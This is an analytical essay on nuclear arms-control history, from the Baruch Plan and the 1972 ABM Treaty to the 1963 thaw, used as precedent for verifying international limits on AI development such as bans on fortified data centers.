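The American plan for atomic energy began as a March 1946 report written largely by J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants to the State Department. They thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's supply of uranium and similar materials and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

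Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it tougher. He opened his speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 by calling its task a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch wanted violators to face certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would keep its bombs until the last stage and could go on making more in the meantime.

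Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Under this plan the United States would disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building a bomb.

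Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw why the Soviet Union would reject the order of steps the Americans proposed. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases across half the globe. Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately, after which the Americans would decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto.

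Smaller steps would have helped only partly, because some concessions cannot be reversed. The State Department's plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which would have reduced what each side had to hand over in advance. But if talks failed, a government could restart a bomb factory it had paused but could not take back the location of a uranium mine it had revealed.

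Much of the public argument was about the veto, which probably mattered less. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had told Americans so often that the veto was vital that he had little room to compromise on it.

In December 1946 the plan won ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were widely understood as a refusal, since no plan could work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

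### Whether agreement was ever possible

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials thought the bomb was needed to defend Europe, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

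Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch's plan was designed as an obvious propaganda ploy. Others attribute Baruch's changes to vanity, a wish to protect private industry, or caution about a Soviet breach. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study issued after the US-Soviet agreements of 1972, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

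*Cold War to Code War*, a paper from ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explains part of the failure, but even a Soviet government willing to share sovereignty would have had to worry about showing its facilities to the only country with atomic bombs. The case that failure was inevitable is fairly strong where it concerns Stalin, though the historical record is thinner for the Soviet side than for the American side. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single episode and that one large shock could have changed the result. The surest conclusion is that better diplomacy alone would not have been enough.

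### The commitment problem in numbers

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one explanation of war. Suppose a leader and a laggard dispute a prize worth 1. The laggard would win a war today with probability 0.4, but that probability will drop to 0.1 after the leader makes a technical breakthrough. Fighting would do damage worth 0.1 to each side, whenever it happened.

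Attacking today is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the laggard and leaves the leader with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Fighting wastes 0.2 of the prize, so both would do better with a settlement that gave the laggard, say, 0.4. But after the breakthrough the leader can get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it will then concede at most 0.2. Even if the leader sincerely promises 0.4 today, the laggard knows the leader will have no reason to keep that promise by then. Since 0.3 is more than 0.2, the laggard attacks.

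A verified limit changes this by restricting what the leader will be able to do. If the limit keeps the laggard's later chance of winning at 0.3, the leader can get only 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it would concede up to 0.4. A deal that gives the laggard 0.3 is then credible, because the leader keeps 0.7 by honouring it.

| Laggard's later chance of winning | Most the leader will concede later | Value of attacking now | Laggard's choice |
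|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Attack |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | A deal is possible |

The leader does not have to give up its whole advantage. Any limit that keeps the laggard's chance above 0.2 leaves room for a deal, even though the laggard is weaker than it was. Verification does not have to be perfect either, provided that the leader offers the laggard enough to make up for the risk of cheating. Suppose the laggard will get 0.4 if the limit holds but only 0.2 if the leader secretly breaks it. The laggard will accept if it thinks the limit has at least an even chance of holding. If the offer is 0.35 instead of 0.4, the laggard needs to be about two-thirds sure that the limit will hold.

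The naval treaty fits the model quite well. Japan expected to fall further behind in a race, and the treaty fixed its relative strength with limits on ships and bases that nobody could exceed quickly. Under the 1946 Baruch Plan, inspection itself would have endangered the Soviet Union, because a survey of its facilities would have identified targets for American bombers and lowered its chances in a war before it received anything in return.

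The United States also had a reason to strike early, because its monopoly would not last. Several American generals and commentators argued for preventive war. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. His proposal resembles using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, except that the leading power would have made the threat. Washington never issued the ultimatum, so nobody knows whether it would have led to inspections or war.

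### Whether AI creates such a breakthrough

The model works only if the laggard expects its position to collapse. Fearon himself doubts that AI will have this effect on a nuclear power, as he argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

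A state with AGI could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or by stopping nearly all of those launched. Fearon argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps, from finding submarines to disabling mobile launchers, and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The rival can also add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a harbour.

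Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, so a weaker side can prevail if it cares more about the issue. North Korea, for example, has kept its nuclear weapons despite its tiny economy and American superiority. Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would give a state only limited power to coerce the United States or China. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological weapons, which both governments have reason to prevent.

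Fearon's argument implies that the laggard's chance in the example might fall only from 0.4 to 0.35. The laggard would then have no reason to attack, and the leader would face little pressure to accept a limit. His argument is strongest where a state's survival is at stake. He concedes that AGI could help a state seize disputed territory before its opponent adapted, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if they are wrong.

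### What the two sides could trade

Most people in this debate put the United States ahead. Mueller's chapter calls it the global leader in developing frontier models, and the July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy places China behind in both models and chips. These two gaps may close at different speeds. A lead in chips is like the American lead in shipyards in 1921, because a rival needs years to build factories. A lead in models is more like the atomic monopoly, because a rival can shorten it by theft or by learning from what others publish. The number of months between two models is also a poor guide to who would win a conflict, so even a precise measure of the gap would leave the probabilities in the bargain uncertain.

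Chip exports are the most concrete thing the leader could offer. By the model's reasoning, chips already delivered are worth more to a laggard than a promise of future benefits. In the example, a transfer of 0.1 before the breakthrough, added to the 0.2 the leader would concede afterwards, equals the value of attacking. But chips also strengthen the laggard's own projects. Selling them would be safer if the leader could disable them remotely, though the laggard would then have less reason to count on them.

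Sharing benefits raises the same question of timing. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests giving states that meet safety and security standards preferential access to some AI capabilities and early access to commercial products. But a leader can withdraw this access at any time. Oppenheimer's group addressed this kind of problem by proposing to spread atomic plants among countries. Similarly, if two states ran a joint AI project with data centers in both, each would keep some of the hardware if the arrangement broke down. This would reassure the laggard, but the leader might reject it for the same reason.

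A ceiling on the leader is the concession that deals most directly with the commitment problem. It need not mean equality, since Japan accepted 60 percent of the American limit when the rest of the package improved its position close to home. The hard part is finding something to limit that is as easy to observe and to distinguish from civilian goods as a battleship. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would allow inspectors to leave the rest of the economy alone. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often identical, so checking them would expose both military and commercial secrets. A limit on the size of a data center would probably be easier to verify than a limit on what happens inside it.

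The lagging power could offer to leave the leader's sites alone, cap its own projects, and open them to inspection. If China thinks of itself as the weaker side, its secrecy may be one of its few bargaining advantages, as it was for the Soviet Union. A sensible leader would ask for openness late in the process, or give up something of similar value at the same time.

### Why the leader may prefer to wait

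A leader that expects to pull further ahead has a reason to delay. In the example, it keeps 0.7 under the verified deal. If it waits, it keeps at least 0.8 if nobody attacks but only 0.5 if the laggard does. Waiting is therefore better if the leader puts the chance of an attack below about 33 percent. If it expects to concede nothing after the breakthrough, that threshold rises to 60 percent. Delaney's estimates in the previous section imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese attacks on American AI, which falls between the two thresholds. A threat can therefore push a leader towards limits, but only if the leader thinks it is quite likely to be carried out.

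American officials after 1945 were confident that they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, said in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use what it had. Yet in September 1944 two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came less than five years after their warning and surprised most of the American military. This history is a reason for some suspicion of a leading power's estimate of its own lead, especially when the estimate supports a policy it already prefers.

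Katzke and Futerman argue that a leading state that understood superintelligence would not want to win the race. They warn that racing risks attack and loss of control, and that whoever did control the technology could overturn the leader's own political system. They treat the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it were sure the other was doing the same. On this view the leader keeps much less than 0.8 by waiting, and verification is the main thing missing. The argument depends on governments believing these dangers are real, and in 1946 most American policymakers were not worried enough about an arms race to accept a compromise that required major concessions.

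The lagging power may also be content to wait. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first, collect what it can through espionage, and rely on adopting the technology faster. Under this plan, China would have little reason to sabotage American projects, because it would be counting on them to succeed.

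## The 1972 US-Soviet agreements: accepted vulnerability and protected surveillance

The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both agreements also protected the satellites that each country used to watch the other. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the limit on defenses as a model for keeping AI projects open to sabotage. The protection of satellites may be a more useful precedent, though it gets less attention in the AI debate.

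### Why a defense could look like a threat

An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, thought building one would start an arms race, because the other side would add missiles until enough got through. A state that wants 100 warheads to reach their targets needs 200 if its rival can stop 100. McNamara also believed the extra missiles would cost less than the interceptors, so the defender would spend more and end up no safer.

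A weak defense could also make a first strike more tempting. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and its rival has 100 perfect interceptors. The interceptors could stop only 100 missiles in a full attack, but if the rival struck first and destroyed 900, the interceptors could stop all 100 that remained. Knowing this, the state with the missiles might fire early if there were a crisis.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, did not accept this reasoning. In London in February 1967 he said that defensive systems saved lives and could not cause an arms race. President Johnson and McNamara tried to persuade him that June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara lectured a "bemused" Kosygin over lunch (National Security Archive, 2021). According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Benjamin Read's summary of the talks, Kosygin said he was shocked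 that McNamara had recommended offensive weapons as cheaper, and he complained of a commercial approach to the problem. He wanted talks to cover "the entire complex of the arms race". Johnson replied that they would, but two days later Kosygin was still objecting to talks about defenses alone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also wanted to settle Vietnam and the Middle East first.

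The Soviet government later agreed to limit defenses, but the evidence on its motives is thin. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, says the Soviets wanted to avoid a costly race in defensive arms. If so, their reasoning was closer to Japan's in 1921 than to McNamara's theory. A state that expects to do badly in an arms race has a reason to stop it, whether or not it thinks vulnerability is good for peace.

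### What the two governments signed

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned nationwide missile defenses. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States kept a site at a missile field. The treaty also banned defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. Such radars took years to build, so one in the wrong place would be an early sign that a state was preparing a nationwide defense.

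The Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two sides negotiated something more permanent. Kieninger gives the ceilings on land-based missile launchers as 1,607 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. For submarine launchers, he gives starting figures of 740 for the Soviet Union and 656 for the United States, which they could raise to 950 and 710 by retiring older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads a missile could carry.

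The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President Clinton tried to amend it so that the United States could build more defenses, but Russia refused. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. His administration wanted defenses against smaller hostile states.

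### What Washington wanted from the treaty

Drawing on American archives, the historian John Maurer finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviet one. This complicates the usual account, in which the superpowers saw that neither could escape destruction and wrote this understanding into a treaty. In 1969 Laird and Packard proposed a system called Safeguard with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on funding its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

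Laird and Packard then began to support strict limits. If Congress would pay for only two sites, they wanted the Soviet Union to have no more than two. They changed their minds when Congress seemed more willing to fund defenses for missile fields. In 1971 American negotiators proposed four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, and then two and one. The Pentagon next proposed that the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers.

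The treaty applied equally to both sides but still allowed testing, as the Pentagon wanted. A complete ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. Officials who shared their view insisted on the withdrawal clause. Maurer argues that for them the US withdrawal in 2002 fulfilled the treaty's purpose, since the treaty had held back Soviet defenses while American technology improved.

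According to the Wilson Center's summary, James Cameron's *The Double Game* argues that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon hid their real beliefs about the arms race. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) argues that American leaders doubted that mutual vulnerability was secure and used arms control to steer the competition towards technology, where they expected to do better. Nixon's private remarks fit both arguments. He told his military chiefs in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves", and Kieninger finds that he had little interest in arms control for its own sake.

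The US government did cite vulnerability in its own explanations. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that each power's ability to destroy the other had created "a sort of interdependence for survival". But he was defending a signed agreement that needed their approval, and at the same briefing he noted that the United States led in warheads. The cost of the Vietnam War and opposition in Congress figure more prominently in the private record. This moderately supports the claim that a standoff leads to limits. Vulnerability made an agreement acceptable, but on the American side the shortage of money and votes probably did more to bring it about.

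### How the race moved into warheads

A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, partly to overwhelm Soviet defenses. The ABM Treaty largely removed this justification by capping those defenses at a low level, but deployment continued.

An example shows the danger. Two sides each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. If each missile carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. The reward for striking first is much greater, even though neither side has built a new launcher.

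Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, foresaw this. In June 1969 he proposed a plan called "Stop-Where-We-Are", which would have banned both MIRVs and missile defenses. He warned that if a treaty leaves some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated that 400 large Soviet missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at American silos. Nixon did not let him present the plan. In 1970 the United States offered a MIRV ban but demanded on-site inspections, which the White House expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet side offered to ban making and deploying MIRVs but not testing them, and satellites could not have verified such a ban.

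Kissinger thought the American lead in warheads would last. A White House letter of June 1972 gave totals of about 5,900 American and 3,700 Soviet warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Kieninger calls the decision not to seek a MIRV ban a self-defeating mistake, though he concedes that nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted one. The best time to propose one was before either side had finished testing, when the United States was also most confident of its lead.

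### Whether arms control works only when nobody needs it

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, made the most sweeping objection to arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that states need arms control when they are hostile enough to fight, but are then too hostile to agree to anything important, and that once relations are good enough for an agreement, the weapons are no longer the danger. On this view, the superpowers could limit missile defenses in 1972 only because neither was going to build many of them.

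One reply is that US-Soviet relations in 1972 were poor. The two countries were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, and Nixon nearly gave up the summit over a North Vietnamese offensive that spring. In 1969 he had tried to make progress on arms control depend on Soviet help in ending the war. The Soviet ambassador rejected the connection, although Kosygin had insisted on it two years earlier. The agreements came while the war was still escalating, which also counts against Gavin's claim that political accommodation must come first.

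The treaty also restrained people who wanted more missile defenses. Without it, the Pentagon could have asked Congress for the thousands of interceptors it wanted, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration had to argue about whether its space-based defenses were legal. But it is hard to say how much the treaty prevented, because Congress might have refused the money anyway and the technology of the 1980s was not ready to deploy.

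Gray's argument is difficult to test because almost any agreement can be taken as proof that nobody needed it. It holds up best on MIRVs, the weapons most in need of a limit, which were left unlimited because the United States was ahead. Some strategists recommend this approach, and NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, which introduces a later study by Maurer, advises Washington not to limit military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. A government that followed this advice in AI would refuse limits on its most advanced models as long as it led, though it might accept a ban on fortified data centers if it had no lead in building them.

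### From Open Skies to satellites

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the two superpowers would exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph the sites from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed it as a plan for spying. The Soviet Union had more to lose, because American bases were fairly easy to find while Soviet secrecy hid weakness as well as strength.

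In July 1956 the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft, which flew higher than Soviet defenses could then reach. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down. The pilot survived, and a summit in Paris two weeks later collapsed amid anger over the flight. That August the Americans recovered their first film from a Corona satellite, which had covered more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet government at first called satellite spying illegal, but it launched its own photographic satellites in 1962 and dropped the complaint the following year.

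Satellites were easier to tolerate than aircraft. The Soviet Union had flown Sputnik over other countries in 1957 without their permission, so it could not easily claim that its sovereignty extended into orbit. Once both sides had satellites, attacking the other's risked retaliation against one's own. Both governments also gained from knowing more, because a military that cannot count its rival's missiles tends to plan for the highest plausible number. Satellite pictures showed where silos were, but missiles on submarines stayed hidden, so a state could be watched closely without losing its ability to retaliate.

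Article XII of the ABM Treaty made this tolerance a legal duty. Each side would check compliance by its own "national technical means" and would not interfere with the other's. Each also promised not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded this checking. The Interim Agreement, which the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, contains the same promises. Monitoring had to respect international law, so the promises protected satellites but not flights like the U-2's. The concealment rule did not require changes in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a navy that already built submarines under a roof could continue. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, dealt with ambiguous cases and accidental interference.

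The physicists Richard Garwin and Roald Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent for openly accepting this kind of monitoring. They write that compliance is verified "when one can reliably detect noncompliance". Satellites met this standard for what the two governments had chosen to limit. Neither had needed to open its territory first, because each had independently acquired the means to watch the other. The treaty then protected those means. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states can begin with their own intelligence and negotiate verification later. But it is not evidence that threats produced the monitoring, since the Soviet Union came to accept satellites nearly ten years before the treaty.

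### What satellites could not see

A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so later negotiators adopted a counting rule. Under the second strategic arms agreement, signed in 1979 but never ratified, any missile of a type that had flown with several warheads counted as carrying them. The rule relied on flight tests because a rival could observe them with radars and listening stations. But the Soviet Union encrypted the radio signals from its test missiles, which led to long disputes over when encryption amounted to concealment.

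Satellites could detect a violation, but getting it corrected could take years. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the Soviet border and not facing outward as the treaty required of early-warning radars. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for years before the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. The delay did little harm because the radar had never been an effective part of a national defense, but a six-year delay would matter much more with AI.

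From the late 1980s, on-site inspections filled some of the remaining gaps. The last of the treaties that followed, New START, entered into force in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It combined inspections with the old ban on interfering with satellites. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kimball reports that the Trump administration had promised a "new era" of arms control among several nuclear powers, but nothing had replaced the treaty when he wrote in September 2026.

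This record partly supports Gray, since the treaty weakened when relations became most dangerous. But the rule against interfering with satellites outlasted the ABM Treaty by more than 23 years because negotiators kept copying it into new agreements. It also remains in a 1974 US-Soviet treaty on underground nuclear tests. The rule lasted longer than the limits it was written to verify because a government that depends on its own satellites loses little by leaving a rival's alone.

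### A ban on buried data centers

A treaty against fortified AI sites, modeled on the 1972 agreements, would first have to define which sites it covers, for example any that can supply more than 50 megawatts to AI chips. It would then ban building these sites underground or under roofs thick enough to stop a missile, or surrounding them with air defenses. Since the ABM Treaty counted systems under construction, this one should also cover excavation. It would also need a clause against disguising a data center as something else.

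The two governments could do much of the checking themselves, because a large underground site produces heaps of excavated rock and later needs power lines and a way to get rid of heat. Commercial satellites would let allies and private researchers look as well. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary site takes two years, the underground version takes six to ten, so a rival would have years to respond after the digging began. Existing bunkers and mines are harder to check because satellites can watch the entrances but cannot show what is inside, though a very large cluster of chips could still be detected by its heat.

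Gray's objection applies to such a ban. Hendrycks and colleagues put the total cost of an underground project in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If that is right, few governments would try it, so they would give up little by accepting a ban, and the ban would change little. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that even rumors of hardening could frighten a rival, so a promise that satellites can confirm is still worth having. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the ban a form of reassurance, and a government that believed it could win by going underground would have the strongest reason to refuse.

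One compromise, modeled on the ABM Treaty, is to let each state protect one small site. A hundred interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads, so the permitted defenses did not threaten deterrence. Similarly, each state might harden enough computing for its military headquarters but far too little to train an advanced model. This exception would bring back the problem that Laird and Packard accepted, because a state could use its legal site as cover for work on a larger one. A complete ban is easier to police, but no government is likely to leave its military computers unprotected.

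Smith's warning about permitted channels applies here too. A state barred from burying its data centers could spread one training run across many ordinary buildings. Each building would be visible and vulnerable to attack, but a rival would have to find and disable many of them at once. A useful treaty would therefore have to treat linked sites as a single project, but satellite images cannot show which buildings are working together.

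### Keeping thieves out and letting rivals in

An AI project also has to be safe from thieves, and this is where the comparison with missile defense is weakest. Thieves would mainly want the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that for the threat of sabotage to keep AI progress slow, security must be strong enough to stop terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. They doubt that anyone can predict whether security will stay within that range.

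A treaty can avoid part of the conflict by limiting only protection against explosives. This is possible because measures against one threat, such as thick concrete against missiles or encryption against hackers, do little or nothing against the other. Developers could still vet their staff, guard their buildings, encrypt the weights and disconnect their most sensitive machines from the internet, and inspectors would have no reason to examine these measures.

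But excellent security against thieves would also block most cyber sabotage, leaving the rival with bribed insiders or physical attacks. A rule meant to preserve a moderate threat would then leave mainly an extreme one. A government may be quite sure that its rival would corrupt some files, yet not believe that it would bomb a data center. Better security therefore makes sabotage less likely but more violent if it occurs.

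The alternative is Delaney's idea of leaving some weaknesses in place for the rival's intelligence service. This might work if only the best-funded agencies could exploit them, but criminals buy and copy the tools that agencies develop, so they would soon be able to exploit them too. Any legislature would dislike learning that its government had deliberately left a dangerous model easier to steal, and the rival could not tell whether a weakness was left for its benefit or as a trap.

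Barnett and Scher instead want governments to build the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI work together, and they rate the risk of war under a regime of sabotage as high. They treat the move from sabotage to a verified agreement as an open research question. If governments did agree to halt a project together when necessary, they would no longer have to keep it vulnerable to a rival's sabotage.

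### What a non-interference rule could protect

The simplest AI equivalent of Article XII would protect satellite imagery. States would promise not to blind cameras with lasers, jam signals, or put covers over data centers under construction to hide them. The exemption for current practices would have to be drafted carefully. It could let data centers remain windowless, but developers also often buy land and electricity through companies whose names don't identify them, and exempting that practice would allow a good deal of concealment.

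The rule could extend to heat and electricity. Almost all the power that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so its cooling equipment and its power supply allow two separate estimates of its size. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 2 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site can run about 50,000 chips. A state would break the rule if it ran hidden generators or faked local grid readings. These estimates would catch a large undeclared site, though an owner could still make a training run's power use look much like a commercial service's.

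A non-concealment rule would be harder to agree on for chip shipments. Advanced chips come from a few factories, so tracking them from the factory could show where compute is accumulating before anyone builds a large site. The rule would ban false labels, shell buyers and hidden stockpiles. But American export controls give Chinese buyers a strong reason to use all three, and openness would expose the routes they use to get around those controls. Beijing would probably want the controls relaxed before it agreed, or at least a guarantee that Washington would not use the information to tighten them.

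Cyber espionage fits the rule worst. A satellite camera cannot damage a silo, but an intruder who can read the files in a data center can often delete them, and one who watches the cooling system may be able to switch it off. An owner who finds an intruder cannot reliably tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues try to separate the two on their escalation ladder, placing spying on developers' messages and devices at the bottom, and stealing weights one step up with covert sabotage. But the same break-in can lead to spying or sabotage. Stealing weights also gives the spy a copy of the model, while photographing a missile only provides information about it.

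A duty to tolerate a rival's hacking would also be stranger than the duty to leave its satellites alone in orbit. A state that found the rival's malicious software in its own computers would have to leave it there, which no security team could responsibly do. At most, governments might promise not to treat the discovery of spying as an attack, and to keep their own spies out of the systems that control power and cooling. The second promise would be difficult to check, since a well-hidden intruder leaves little evidence of where it has been.

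Hacking into a rival's AI company today resembles the U-2 flights more than satellite surveillance. It takes place inside the other state's territory, it succeeds only while defenses are poor, and its discovery can wreck a negotiation. No treaty legalised the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. Satellites replaced them and could collect most of the same information without entering Soviet airspace or posing a threat of damage. Monitoring built into AI chips might one day play a role similar to that of satellites, but a state would have to allow it inside its territory.

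## Unilateral steps and reciprocation: 1963, 1991 and AI

The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate. A government that wants restraint sooner can act first and hope its rival follows. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a method, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). GRIT begins with a concession, whereas MAIM begins with a threat, so GRIT's record helps to show whether rivals need new threats to accept limits.

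### Osgood's rules

Osgood saw each superpower waiting for the other to concede first. Under GRIT, one of them breaks the deadlock with a series of small steps. An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes most of his rules. The government announces each step before taking it and explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Without that explanation, the rival might mistake a cut in forces for a budget saving or a sign of weakness. In the announcement, the government also invites the rival to reciprocate "in some form", which lets the rival choose a concession it can accept.

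The government then takes the step whatever the rival's answer, and keeps taking other small steps for a considerable time, even if relations worsen elsewhere. A hostile rival will probably suspect a trick at first, so one gesture does little to convince it. The steps should also range across trade, science, diplomacy and weapons, so that no one part of the country's defenses bears all the risk.

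To limit the danger, the government must also keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. It must take riskier steps only after the rival has matched earlier ones. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States could reverse unanswered steps without major harm to its security.

The scores from the first section show why small steps matter. A state that stops completely risks falling from 2 points to 0 in the hope of reaching 3, which is worthwhile only if the chance of reciprocation is above two in three. If the state instead begins with a tenth of the concession and goes no further unless the rival responds, it risks 0.2 points, and a chance above one in six is enough. This assumes that a tenth of the concession carries a tenth of the risk, which would be wrong if a small delay could make a state lose a decisive lead.

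### The moratorium that Moscow ended

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 began with a unilateral announcement. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the announcement to 31 March 1958, when the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. All three countries tested hurriedly for the next seven months, and the pause took effect only in November.

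The testing pause lasted nearly three years without a treaty. Negotiators could not agree on how to detect underground explosions, and officials on both sides wanted to resume testing. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare. The United States could detect the tests at once, but it had not been able to stop the preparations, and its own readiness to test had declined. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not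 begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962.

The moratorium broke several of Osgood's rules. The first offer was conditional, neither side followed it with larger steps, and the United States did not stay ready to respond. An AI pause could fail in the same way if one state kept its chips, data and staff ready for a large training run while the other let its teams disperse.

### The thaw of 1963

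President Kennedy made a better-planned attempt in a speech at American University on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and he announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on 20 June to set up a hotline for use in a crisis. In early July Khrushchev offered to accept a ban that left out underground tests, and by 25 July negotiators had agreed on a text.

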